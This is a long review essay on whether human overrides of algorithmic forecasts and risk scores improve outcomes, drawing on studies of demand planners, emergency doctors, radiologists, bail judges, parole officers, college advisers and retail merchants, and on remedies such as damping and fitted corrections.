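McKinley and colleagues attribute the stronger reaction to disappointed expectations. People expect more from AI because they know it draws on extensive data and complex methods, so a bad forecast surprises them more. But the planners' adjustments also followed the algorithm's errors. They lowered forecasts that had been too high, raised those that had been too low, and made smaller adjustments as the algorithm improved. Correcting for the last error is sensible if a model's errors persist from month to month, but it adds noise if they are random. The AI label is poor evidence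 about which kind of error occurred, so it shouldn't much affect the size of the correction.

This kind of aversion may be fairly easy to reduce. *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic* (2024) reports an experiment in which guidance on the accuracy of both kinds of forecast could eliminate the effects of feedback on people's choice between them. A planner who knows the model's long-run accuracy presumably has less reason to give much weight to its latest error.

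### Confidence as a filter for overrides

Meehl's idea of checking a clinician's confidence against his record suggests accepting an override only when the clinician feels much surer than usual. For this to work, people must be noticeably more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, but they can be right less often than they think.

Participants in Sieck and Arkes's experiments who had access to the equation gave an average confidence of about 75%, and they were only 3 to 7 points more confident when their prediction was right than when it was wrong. Across all conditions, including those without the equation, the average correlation between confidence and correctness was between 0.13 and 0.25.

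A rough calculation shows that filtering overrides by confidence helps little. Suppose a quarter of a person's overrides are right, as in these experiments, and that confidence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 points for both right and wrong overrides, but averages 5 points higher for the right ones. If the clinic accepts only the most confident fifth of overrides, about 37% of those will be right, and if it accepts only the most confident twentieth, about 43% will be. In yes-or-no predictions, an override needs to be right more than half of the time, so the clinic should still reject them all.

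This may be too harsh on Meehl's idea, because the jurors' task contained no real exceptions. Someone who has seen the professor's plaster cast should be far more confident than someone who has a feeling about his mood, and that difference in confidence would be a good guide to accuracy. Confidence probably works best as a filter when it comes from a fact that others can check, but in that case the clinic could ask for the fact instead.

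Some people have well-calibrated confidence, meaning that when they say they are 80% sure, they are right about 80% of the time. Sieck and Arkes cite a 1987 study by Keren in which expert bridge players were extremely well calibrated about whether they would make their contracts, while less experienced players were overconfident. But bridge is highly structured and gives a clear result after every hand, and few clinicians or planners work under such conditions.

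Sieck and Arkes also tried to train people to be better calibrated. In their second experiment, some participants saw a bar chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy, with separate results for the cases in which they had disagreed with the equation. The chart made no difference. The researchers suspected that participants had dismissed the first set of cases as unusually tricky or had ignored the chart.

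In the third experiment, participants had to answer questions about their own results from memory, including how much they should adjust their confidence and in which direction. This training worked better: participants looked at the equation on 68% of trials, compared with 48% for a control group, and agreed with it on 87% instead of 78%. Their accuracy was 68%, against 64% for the control group. But their confidence was no more correlated with correctness than the control group's (0.19 against 0.21), so the training led people to disagree with the equation less often without making them better at choosing when to disagree.

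## Whether the person overriding knows something the model does not

A person can know more about a case than a model does and still predict it worse. Suppose a man comes to an emergency room with bleeding in the gut and tells the doctor that he takes blood thinners, which the hospital's risk score ignores. The doctor now has private information, but it improves the prediction only if patients on blood thinners do worse than others with the same score. The doctor also has to give it roughly the right weight and ignore whatever else about the man is striking but irrelevant.

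Each of these claims needs its own test. Researchers can establish that the doctor had private information by comparing what she knew with the model's inputs. They can test whether that information predicts anything by looking at patients who have the same model inputs but whom doctors judged differently. To test whether doctors use it well, researchers can compare the results of doctors' decisions, including overrides, with what the model would have achieved alone.

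A person can easily have private information and still fail the other two tests. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, gives remorse and gang tattoos as examples of relevant facts that a judge may see and an algorithm can't. But the judge also sees the defendant's demeanour, which may reveal little or nothing about risk. Demand planners also have plenty of information the model lacks, but the pooled data contained only weak evidence that they used it effectively.

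### Patients who look identical to the model

If two patients have identical records, any model that uses only those records must give them the same risk. A doctor who can tell which of them will get worse must be using something else. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, turned this idea into a statistical test:

1. Pair up patients whose recorded facts are identical, or as close as possible.
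2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the doctors' decisions about the two patients. Repeat this for all the pairs many times, to create perhaps 1,000 artificial datasets.
3. Count the wrong decisions in each dataset. If the doctors know nothing beyond the recorded facts, the real data should look like just another shuffle. If the real data contain fewer errors than almost all the shuffles, the doctors' decisions contain extra information.

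Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding at three American hospitals. The Glasgow-Blatchford score rates these patients on nine facts, including pulse, blood pressure and liver disease. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient then needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or had to return within 30 days.

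The doctors admitted 86% of patients and made the right decision for 55%. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been more accurate, with 80% admitted and the right decision for 60%. That rule would have caught 98% of the patients who needed care, slightly fewer than the 99% the doctors caught.

Yet the doctors clearly knew something that wasn't in the records. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical recorded facts, 44 pairs differed in both decision and outcome. Swapping the two decisions changes the number of errors only in these pairs. In 42 of the 44, the doctors had admitted the patient who turned out to need it and sent the other one home. Coin tosses would produce a result that good less than once in ten billion tries.

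Admission may itself have made the recorded outcome more likely, because only an admitted patient can have an urgent procedure in hospital. Alur and colleagues point out that a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decides on the procedure, and that the data include patients who came back. This reduces the problem but doesn't fully remove it. The result also depends on the nine facts recorded. If a hospital added blood thinners to the score, the doctors' advantage might shrink.

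The test doesn't reveal which patients benefit from a doctor's opinion. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, sorted 2,893 of these patients by the same nine facts and got 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. With X-rays the difficulty is worse, since no two images are identical. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore use a looser definition. A group of cases counts as indistinguishable if no model in a chosen set can predict the differences within it:

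|covariance of f(X) and Y within the group| ≤ α, for every model f in the set

Here X is the recorded data, Y is the outcome and α is a small tolerance. If human judgments still correlate with outcomes within such a group, people are adding something that none of those models provides.

They tried this on 500 chest X-rays, using eight of the best models from a public competition to detect a collapsed lung. For 148 patients, or about 30%, all eight models predicted a collapse. The published error rates imply that 42 of these patients didn't have one. They also imply the following results for three radiologists who read the same images.

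| Radiologist | Correctly cleared (of 42 without a collapse) | Wrongly cleared (of 106 with a collapse) | Share of disagreements with the models that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 17 | 51% |
| 2 | 20 | 29 | 41% |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 53% |

All three cleared a larger share of the sound lungs than of the collapsed ones, so their judgments contained information that the models had missed. But as overrides, their disagreements made little net difference for two of them and did harm for the third, since a person with useful information can still act on it too freely.

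The radiologists also had no private information in the strict sense, because they and the models saw only the X-ray. They must have read it differently. The answer counted as correct was the majority view of five other radiologists, so part of their advantage may be that they read X-rays the way their colleagues do.

### Bail judges at the same release rate

The best evidence on whether people use private information well comes from a bail court. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm gave each defendant points for facts such as age and criminal history, and recommended release or detention before trial. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. All the judges had private information,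 because their report included facts the algorithm left out, such as homelessness, details of the charge and warnings from a pretrial officer.

Comparing the judges with the algorithm is harder than it sounds. A strict judge who releases only the safest-looking defendants will usually see less misconduct among them, meaning missed court dates or new arrests, than a lenient judge with the same skill. Angelova and colleagues therefore hold the release rate fixed:

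effect of discretion = misconduct rate among those the judge released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants, lowest risk first

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them (17.5%) miss court or are arrested again. If 12 of the 80 the algorithm would have released (15%) would have done so, the judge's discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.5 percentage points. The effect is zero for a judge who is stricter than the algorithm but ranks defendants in the same order.

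The algorithm's 80 would include some people whom the judge detained, so their outcomes are missing. Angelova and colleagues fill the gap by using the court's rotating shifts, which assign judges almost at random among people arrested at the same time and place. Each judge therefore sees a similar mix of defendants, and the lenient judges' cases provide evidence about the people whom strict judges detain.

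Angelova and colleagues take all the defendants with risk scores below some cutoff and plot each judge's release rate for that group against the misconduct rate among those the judge released. They fit a straight line and extend it to a release rate of 100%. This gives the misconduct rate if the court released the whole group, as the algorithm would with that cutoff. They repeat this for a range of cutoffs to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate they need. The estimated misconduct rate is 13.8% for the defendants whom the algorithm recommends releasing and 14.7% for all defendants.

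Extrapolating beyond the data is always a little risky, but the extrapolation here is short because some judges release nearly everyone with a low score. When Angelova and colleagues instead stopped at the most lenient judge and made the assumptions most favourable to the judges about the remaining defendants, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm fell only from 90% to 87%.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Of the judges, 90% did worse than the algorithm, and an estimated 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among the defendants the judges released and an estimated 14.7% for all defendants. Releasing everyone would apparently have lowered the rate, although total misconduct would have risen from about 13 cases per 100 defendants to 15.

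The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues kept the 90% and 10% figures when the *Review of Economic Studies* published the work in 2025. The 69% figure is much less certain because it has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could be well under half or close to all. Ten percent of 62 judges is about six people, a small sample for judging what good overriders are like.

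### What the better judges did differently

To compare the judges, Angelova and colleagues put those with at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm in a low-skill group and the rest in a high-skill group. The high-skill group is therefore defined more loosely than the 10%, since it can include judges who probably do worse than the algorithm.

The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often. A judge's experience, gender, race, political affiliation, law degree and past work as a prosecutor didn't predict which group the judge was in. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but one such result could easily be due to chance when this many traits are compared.

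The high-skill and low-skill judges also used the facts available to the algorithm in similar ways. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's decisions from those facts alone. If the judges had followed these predicted decisions, both groups would have had nearly the same misconduct rate, slightly above the algorithm's. The high-skill judges' actual rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's, and the low-skill judges' was 3.5 points above it. The difference between the groups must come from something else, most plausibly how they handled private information.

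Low-skill judges misused some of the information in the report. They were more inclined to detain people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicts misconduct well. They gave too little weight to the pretrial officer's warnings, which do predict it. But consistent mistakes of this kind, including those with the algorithm's own inputs, account for only about 1 of the 3.5 points. Most of the rest seems to come from inconsistency.

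Judges can become inconsistent by reacting to a recent case, much as forecasters react to a recent error. Very rarely, a judge hears the case of someone arrested for a homicide or other serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Such a case provides almost no information about the next defendant, but over the following four shifts, low-skill judges' release rate was 5.6 percentage points lower, while high-skill judges' rate hardly changed. Across all the judges, the additional people detained were mainly low-risk defendants, and misconduct among those released did not noticeably fall.

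In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill group gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and less to demographic facts such as race. High-skill judges were also 9 points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to require supervision, while low-skill judges relied more on cash bail. This complicates the result, because treatment or supervision may itself prevent misconduct. Some high-skill judges may have done better because they helped the people they released, without being any better at predicting who would offend.

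### Overrides of offender risk scores

Prison and probation services often let staff override a risk score in exceptional cases. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* covers a tool for assessing offenders in Ontario, where staff overrode the score in 15.4% of cases, and 94.1% of those overrides raised the risk level. The adjusted levels generally did worse than the original ones at separating people who reoffended from those who didn't.

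Guay and Parent's 2018 study of a related tool, *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk*, takes its title from Meehl's example. Parent et al. (2022), in *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI*, cite it among the studies in which overrides reduced a tool's predictive value. The tools had plenty of room for improvement. Their accuracy is usually measured as the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an analysis of 68 studies in which the average for general offending was 0.66.

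Nearly all the overrides in Ontario raised the offender's risk level, which suggests that caseworkers were acting more out of caution than on information the tool lacked. Unless a tool systematically understates risk, real exceptions should occur in both directions. A caseworker who meets an offender should sometimes find a steady job or a supportive family that the score missed.

But these studies may be unfair to the staff, because a correct override will look like a mistake if the higher risk level leads to closer supervision that prevents a crime. Parole in Georgia shows how hard it is to avoid this problem. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examined 8,352 parolees whose scores were close to a boundary between supervision levels. Officers chose stricter supervision than the algorithm recommended for 1,254 of them and lighter supervision for 941. After adjustment for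 recorded differences, the parolees under stricter supervision were 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to be arrested within three years. Lighter supervision made no clear difference.

Assamidanov and Powell conclude that officers put extra supervision where it does good. They argue that officers would choose stricter supervision for the riskier parolees, so its true benefit is probably even larger than estimated. This assumes that officers can recognize the riskier parolees, which is what needs testing. The figures are equally consistent with officers picking people who were already less likely to be arrested. Parolees under stricter supervision were slightly older and had fewer past arrests for drug and property offences. Officers could also choose them for reasons missing from the file, and adjusting for what the file records can't correct for that.

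### Advisers who are supposed to change the outcome

College advising shows the same problem more clearly, because its purpose is to prevent the poor outcomes that are forecast. In a randomized trial at Georgia State University, 520 students had intensive advising supported by an early-warning system, and 517 had ordinary advising. After six years, the intensive programme had raised the graduation rate by 7%. But the trial compared whole programmes, so the result doesn't show how much the advisers' own judgment contributed.

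In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) looked for that contribution in the advisers' records. They call an action expertly targeted if it helps the student, the adviser chose it because of information the algorithm lacked, and that information is why it helps this student more than it would help others. In one example, a student had a medical condition that made long walks impossible, and the adviser worked out a timetable with classrooms close together. Recommending a timetable to everyone wouldn't count, even if it was useful.

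They then adapted the swapping test by pairing students who had similar characteristics at enrolment and checking whether each of 20 kinds of action was related to the students' later results. Five kinds were related to results, four to grades and one to whether the student returned the next term. These five made up 5,615 of the 8,385 recorded actions, which is the basis for the estimate that two thirds of the advisers' actions were plausibly expert.

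That estimate is generous, because it counts every action of a kind that passed the test. Schechtman and colleagues also prove that no test on this sort of data can establish expert targeting. An action may be associated with good results because it works, because the adviser chose the right students, or both. For example, recommending a timetable was associated with returning the next term, but students who plan to return are more likely to ask for one. Three of the five kinds of action were associated with lower grades, which could mean that the advisers were good at spotting students in trouble or that their advice did harm.

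Another weakness of the pairing is that it used what the university knew when students enrolled, not their later grades. An adviser who merely looked up last term's results would seem to have private information, although an early-warning system could easily use the same results. The advisers' written comments are better evidence of real private information, because they mention money problems and personal circumstances. It is still unclear how much the advisers improved students' results by using this information.

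### Aims that the outcome measure leaves out

People who appear to override badly may have a different goal from the one being measured. The Georgia parole officers could be an example. The parolees for whom they chose stricter supervision had an average of 1.3 past arrests for violence, compared with 0.9 for those whose officers followed the algorithm. The officers may have cared more about how serious a new crime would be than about how likely it was, and a study that counts all arrests alike would not show this.

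The bail court is a good place to test the objection because the law there allows judges only one aim, which is to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low. Judges may still have other aims, and Angelova and colleagues checked several. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, so that an assault counted for more than a missed court date, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. When they looked separately at groups defined by race, age, education or the seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse in every group.

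Racial fairness doesn't explain the results either. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, about a third of the judges released white and non-white defendants at more similar rates than the algorithm did. But the more accurate judges also tended to be fairer, so the less accurate ones weren't giving up accuracy for fairness.

These checks can't detect an aim based on something outside the data, such as sympathy for defendants with children at home. If that aim has nothing to do with risk, acting on it is like making some decisions at random. That can make a judge worse than the algorithm, but not worse than releasing people at random, which would require favouring people who are riskier than average. Sympathy could therefore account for some of the 90%, but hardly for the 69%, if that less certain figure is right.

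Judges may also want to avoid blame, and a recommendation can help protect them from it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* reports results consistent with recommendations changing the consequences judges face for certain decisions. Self-protection might explain why some judges detain low-risk people after a notorious case, but it is not a good reason to allow it.

In other settings the objection is much stronger. Emergency doctors have good reason to admit many patients unnecessarily if it means missing fewer severe bleeds, so their 55% accuracy is weak evidence about their skill. The swapping test avoids this problem because it changes which patients the doctors admit but not how many, so its result doesn't depend on how much worse a missed bleed is than an unnecessary admission. Sentencing overrides are harder to judge. Angelova and colleagues note that judges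 may lawfully pursue several aims in sentencing, while the algorithms often cover only some of them. An override that increases reoffending could therefore still be the right decision.

### Picking out skilled people in advance

If a tenth of judges really improve on the algorithm, a court would want to identify them before letting them override it. Judges' backgrounds are little help, and how often they override isn't a dependable guide either. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which hiring managers who overrode test results more often ended up with worse employees, but the bail judges showed no such pattern.

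A judge's record is more useful, because skill seems to last. For the 54 judges with enough cases, Angelova and colleagues compared performance in the earlier and later halves of each judge's cases. After allowing for chance, the correlation between the two was 0.64. If a judge's earlier record predicted a misconduct rate 1 percentage point higher than a colleague's, the judge's rate in the later half was, on average, about 0.7 points higher.

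The problem is that a court needs a long record. As a rough illustration, suppose 10 judges in 100 have a misconduct rate 1.5 points below the algorithm's and the other 90 have one 2.8 points above it, which roughly matches the study's average. Each judge releases 83% of defendants, and about 15% of those released miss court or are arrested again.

| Cases per judge | Judges who appear better than the algorithm | Of these, judges who really are better |
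|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28 | 6 or 7 |
| 600 | 12 | 8 |

After 100 cases, most of the judges who look good have been lucky. After 600, which is about the average number per judge over the three and a half years of the study, about two-thirds of the judges who look good really are. Even that figure is optimistic, because it assumes that the court knows the algorithm's misconduct rate exactly. Angelova and colleagues consider most of their estimates for individual judges too imprecise to be reliable. Cases in their study were also assigned to judges almost at random, whereas a court that sends its hardest cases to its most trusted judges would have trouble making a fair comparison.

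The swapping method would give a hospital little evidence about a single doctor. Only about 4 pairs in 100 were informative in the emergency-room data, so a doctor with 200 patients, or 100 pairs, would provide about four useful comparisons. Even if she got all four right, someone tossing a coin would do as well one time in sixteen.

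## Overrides judged by profit instead of forecast error

A planner's change can make a forecast less accurate and still make the company money, because a forecast affects profit only through the decision based on it. Suppose a car-parts store is deciding whether to stock one water pump for a year. A sale earns $60, while an unsold pump costs $10 to hold. There is a 30% chance that one customer will want the pump and a 70% chance that nobody will. A customer whose car won't run will go elsewhere if the store has no pump.

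The software forecasts sales of zero, and the store stocks whatever the forecast says. A planner changes the zero to one. The average miss rises from 0.3 units to 0.7, so the override fails when judged by forecast value added. But the store now has a 30% chance of earning $60 and a 70% chance of losing $10, which raises its expected profit from zero to $11. Across 100 such stores, the override adds an expected 40 units of forecast error and $1,100 of profit.

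Stocking the pump pays whenever

chance of a sale > cost of an unsold unit / (cost of an unsold unit + profit lost by running out)

which here is 10/70, or about 14%. This is a simple case of the newsvendor model, named after a seller who must buy newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. *Post-Experiment Decisions* (2026) describes the lopsided payoff once the firm has committed to its stock: every unsold unit costs money, but high demand brings little extra profit because the firm can't sell more than it has. The costs can also run the other way, as Culverhouse College of Business' *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right* points out. If a sale earned $10 and an unsold unit cost $60, the store should leave the shelf empty even with a 70% chance of a sale, although one would then be the better forecast. Software that knew both costs would make the right choice in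 either case without a planner's help.

Entering stocking decisions as forecasts, as the retailer's planners did in the four-company study, also hides mistakes. Suppose a planner expects sales of 450 units, adds 50 to be safe and enters 500. If sales are 500, the forecast looks perfect in the record, although the planner underestimated demand and the store had no margin left. Fildes and colleagues note in their 2006 working paper that restocking systems assume an unbiased forecast, so the software may add its own safety margin to the planner's. An analyst can't easily remove these margins afterwards, because some forecasters prefer to forecast high and others low. Fildes and colleagues cite an American survey in which 70.4% preferred to forecast low, while Fahimnia and colleagues cite a survey in which respondents leaned the other way.

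### Vetoes over the removal of products

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, judged overrides by their effect on profit. An American auto parts retailer had a tool that flagged underperforming products for removal from particular stores. The tool forecast demand for each item in each store from local car registrations, the weather and product histories, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The company's merchants, the buyers who decide what its stores stock, rejected more than half of the proposed removals.

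To measure how the vetoes affected profit, the company ran a trial in which, for each flagged product, it followed the tool in a random 15% of the stores and the merchants in the other 85%. The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products, but the main analysis used only the 4,397 that the tool had flagged in at least 30 stores. Each of these products was in both groups, so differences between products can't explain the result.

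The merchants' vetoes reduced profitability by an estimated 5.77%. Keeping a product can lose money even if it sells now and then. For example, a pump with a 10% chance of selling loses an average of $3 a year per store, and a merchant who remembers the occasional sale may not notice. The 5.77% estimate is not very precise. The estimated loss was between 1.7 and 2.6 times its standard error, depending on the assumed cost of holding stock, so chance could account for a good part of it.

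The vetoes raised profitability by more than 23% for growth-stage products, which are new to the market, and the statistical evidence for this result was much stronger. The merchants lost money on mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority.

George Mason University attributes the gain on new products to private information. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets replacement parts through a dealership, which buys them from the manufacturers. Suppliers therefore see demand for a part before the retailer does, and the researchers learned in interviews that merchants and suppliers often discuss it. This is plausible, but the profit figures don't show which vetoes followed such a conversation. The tool might also flag new products too readily because it has little sales history for them. In that case, a merchant who kept every new product would have done well without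 knowing anything about them, and the company could have got much of the benefit from a rule against removing new products.

### Changes to the forecast behind the decision

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports the later experiment, in which merchants at a spare-parts chain could change the demand forecast, but an inventory algorithm still used that forecast to make the stocking decisions. The web appendix by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele covers 17,476 products, 24 merchants and 454,252 observations. The algorithm used its own forecasts for some products and forecasts that merchants had been free to change for others. The experiment therefore compared different products, but the two groups had similar margins, earlier stock levels and supplier sizes.

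Profit was 4.92% higher on average with the merchants' changes. Profit was still higher with them in all seven robustness checks, including one that limited the influence of extreme profits and two that varied the cost of holding stock.

These merchants altered the forecasts for about 80% of established products, by an average of roughly 13% to 17%. Meehl's advice to override "very, very seldom" would have been bad advice here, probably because the merchants had a steady supply of modestly useful information instead of an occasional broken-leg case.

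Kesavan and colleagues also work out how the changes improved the forecasts. Any change adds variation of its own, so it reduces the overall error only if it tends to go against the system forecast's error strongly enough:

change in error variance = variance of the changes + 2 × covariance of the changes with the system forecast's errors

The merchants' changes had a variance of 2,361 and a covariance with the errors of −2,065, so they reduced the error variance by about 1,770. Correcting a steady bias contributed almost nothing. The best weight on the changes was therefore 2,065/2,361, or 87%, so damping them would hardly have helped. For the manufacturers' increases in the four-company study, the best weight was only 45%.

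The benefit varied greatly across products. The table shows the average squared forecast error in each group, scaled by the number of stores to make the groups comparable. "Earnings" are a product's unit sales times its unit margin in the year before the experiment.

| Products | Algorithm alone | With merchants' changes |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-earning half | 2.55 | 1.81 |
| Lower-earning half | 2.18 | 2.69 |
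| Growth-stage (521 products) | 5.98 | 2.35 |
| Established | 2.26 | 2.25 |
| Large suppliers | 1.64 | 1.49 |
| Small suppliers | 3.12 | 3.04 |

Only the improvements for higher-earning and growth-stage products are statistically clear. Yet the merchants also raised profit on established products, for which the average error hardly changed. Their changes seem to have reduced the error for high earners in this group and increased it for low earners by about the same amount. These separate error changes are uncertain, but the profit gain on the high earners is clear. The two effects cancel out in an average that counts every product equally, but a better forecast for a product that earns a lot adds much more profit than is lost through a worse forecast for one that earns almost nothing. Forecast accuracy can therefore be misleading even if running out and overstocking cost the same.

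The results are similar when products are grouped by supplier size. The merchants' changes raised profit more for products from large suppliers than for those from smaller suppliers, although they reduced forecast error by about the same small amount for both.

Kesavan and colleagues then divided the products into tenths by earnings. The merchants clearly raised profit in the top three tenths, which accounted for 91% of all earnings. They reduced it in the second, third and fourth tenths from the bottom, which accounted for about 2.5%, and made no clear difference in the other four. Limiting the merchants to the top three tenths would have produced a gain about 7% larger than letting them change everything, and they would have had far fewer forecasts to review. That estimate is biased slightly upward because the researchers chose the cutoff after seeing the results.

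### Why one experiment favoured the merchants

The two experiments may have taken place at the same company, since George Mason University reported in 2021 that Kesavan and Kushwaha were planning further experiments with the retailer. The obvious difference between the experiments is that merchants overrode the tool's decision in the first and the algorithm's input in the second.

A merchant who vetoes the removal of a pump has to judge the chance of a sale and weigh it against the cost of holding the pump. People are often bad at weighing the two. Culverhouse College of Business mentions earlier research that blamed poor stocking decisions on a reluctance to disappoint customers or a habit of chasing last period's demand. A merchant who changes the forecast instead can leave the costs to the algorithm. A veto also doesn't show the company how likely the merchant thinks a sale is, since a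 merchant who sees a 15% chance and one who sees a 90% chance both keep the pump.

Laboratory evidence supports this explanation. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises eight experiments by Flicker (2025) in which a method that converts managers' forecasts into stock orders did better than both the managers' own orders and purely algorithmic ones. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* notes that human judgment can also be a useful input even when the person forecasts worse than the algorithm. But neither field experiment let merchants both adjust the algorithm's output and provide input to it for the same products, so comparing the two experiments doesn't isolate the effect of moving human judgment from output to input.

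The choice of products, particularly how much they earned, could explain much of the difference by itself. The first experiment included only products that the tool had flagged as underperforming, and many of these probably resembled the low earners on which merchants also lost money in the second. Those later losses were small in absolute terms, but they could be a sizeable percentage of what such products earn. If so, merchants could have had the same skill in both experiments, and the first left out the products where that skill was worth most. A larger share of new products can't be the reason, because only 3% of the products in the second experiment were in the growth stage, and a rough calculation from the published effects suggests that established products provided about three quarters of the total gain.

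This is an inference across two studies. The differences between products within each study are better supported, because the researchers could compare merchants with the algorithm separately for each kind of product. In both studies, the merchants did especially well with new products.

The algorithm's quality also matters, but people don't always improve on a weak algorithm. In the second experiment, the merchants reduced error most for growth-stage products, where the algorithm did worst. The algorithm's error was also nearly twice as large for small suppliers' products as for large suppliers', but the merchants barely reduced the error for small suppliers' products, presumably because they knew less about them. The algorithm was about equally accurate for high and low earners, yet the merchants improved only the forecasts for high earners, perhaps because they took more care where more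 money was at stake. These comparisons don't show whether the second experiment's algorithm was better or worse overall than the first experiment's tool.

They also can't show whether the people were better. The merchants in the second experiment may have been more skilled, or under less pressure to keep particular products. A separate study of a car-parts retailer suggests that such pressure can matter a lot. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, written by the study's researchers, reports that managers overrode a model's stocking recommendations in 48% of cases. They probably shouldn't have done so in 38% of all cases, or almost four in five overrides.

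Only 7% of the managers' overrides at company-owned stores reduced the recommended stock, compared with 37% at independent stores, whose owners worried more about cash and suspected the model was a sales ploy. The managers often gave in to these owners and left out products that would probably have sold. They overrode the model about equally often at both kinds of store, so a company that tracked only the override rate would have missed the problem. However, the study's main measure of a decision was whether the products were likely to sell, and an owner short of cash may have good reason not to stock a part that will sell eventually.

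Kesavan and Kushwaha's first experiment is therefore weak evidence that merchants should never override a decision, and the second is weak evidence that changing forecasts is always safer. A retailer could separate the explanations by letting the same merchants change the forecast for some randomly chosen products and only veto the algorithm's decision for the others.

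## Ways to use human knowledge without free overrides

A company can use its planners' knowledge without accepting every change they make. The oldest way is to average their forecasts with the software's. If a manager forecasts sales of 130 units without seeing the software's forecast of 100, the company uses 115. Blattberg and Hoch tested combinations of model and manager in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, measuring accuracy by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast explains. In cross-validated tests, combining the two raised R² by an average of 0.09, or 16%, above the better of the two alone, which implies a rise from roughly 0.56 to 0.65.

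The drawback is that someone has to make a second, independent forecast for every product. According to Fildes and Goodwin, the retailer in the four-company study had four forecasters and more than 26,000 forecasts to make each week. Planners usually see the system forecast first and then change it, so averaging the two forecasts simply halves the change.

Damping takes no extra work, and it can help because halving a change removes more of its noise than of its information. But it suits planners who overshoot. A planner who expects sales of 160, sees that the software forecasts 100, and cautiously enters 130 has already halved the change, and halving it again gives 115.

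### Four companies' records as a test

Fildes and colleagues compared damping with other remedies in their 2006 working paper. They fitted their corrections to roughly the first 80% of each company's records and tested them on the rest. This is a harder test than using randomly drawn records, because planners' habits may change over time.

One remedy was a fitted correction, which estimates from past records how much of a planner's change to apply:

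corrected forecast = a × system forecast + b × planner's change

Increases and cuts get separate weights, with a applied to the software's forecast and b to the planner's adjustment. For the manufacturers, a was close to 1, and b was 0.45 for increases and 0.99 for cuts. If a planner raised a forecast from 100 to 130, the corrected forecast would be about 112, while a forecast cut to 70 would stay at about 70. For the retailer's increases, a was 0.86 and b was 0.27, so a forecast raised from 100 to 130 would become 95, which is below the software's original forecast. Many of the retailer's increases were stocking decisions and gave little reason to expect higher sales.

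The table gives the results on the test records. Each cell lists the mean percentage error, then the median.

| Forecasts changed | System forecast | Planners' final forecast | Changes halved | Fitted correction | Smaller half of changes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised (639) | 32.3 / 21.0 | 42.5 / 21.7 | 38.1 / 18.1 | 32.9 / 18.9 | 45.1 / 20.0 |
| Manufacturers, lowered (720) | 52.6 / 19.2 | 29.8 / 18.3 | 49.3 / 16.9 | 28.6 / 18.4 | 36.0 / 18.4 |
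| Retailer, raised (627) | 30.3 / 26.1 | 47.7 / 41.8 | 38.5 / 31.1 | 27.4 / 21.1 | 47.3 / 35.6 |
| Retailer, lowered (612) | 35.2 / 28.0 | 23.6 / 19.4 | 27.8 / 23.2 | 18.9 / 11.8 | 27.0 / 21.3 |

Halving the upward adjustments made the adjusted forecasts more accurate at both kinds of company. Their mean error was still higher than that of the unadjusted system forecasts, so by this measure the companies would have done better to ignore upward adjustments altogether. But at the manufacturers, the median error was lower with the halved adjustments than with none. Percentage errors are also biased against upward adjustments.

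Halving the planners' cuts made many forecasts worse, because planners had already cut by about the right amount or too little. But the manufacturers' mean error of 49.3% after halving probably exaggerates the harm. Halving a cut gives the average of the statistical and adjusted forecasts, and the error of that average can't exceed the average of their two errors. On identical cases, the mean error after halving could therefore have been at most 41.2%. Fildes and colleagues left out the most extreme errors before averaging, and perhaps they left out different cases for different methods. The manufacturers' median error fell when cuts were halved, but only because of one of the three companies.

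The fitted correction had the lowest mean error in three of the four groups and came within a point of the lowest in the fourth. Most of the improvement was at the retailer. For the manufacturers, the correction came close to the rule of halving the increases and leaving the cuts alone, which anyone could apply without statistics.

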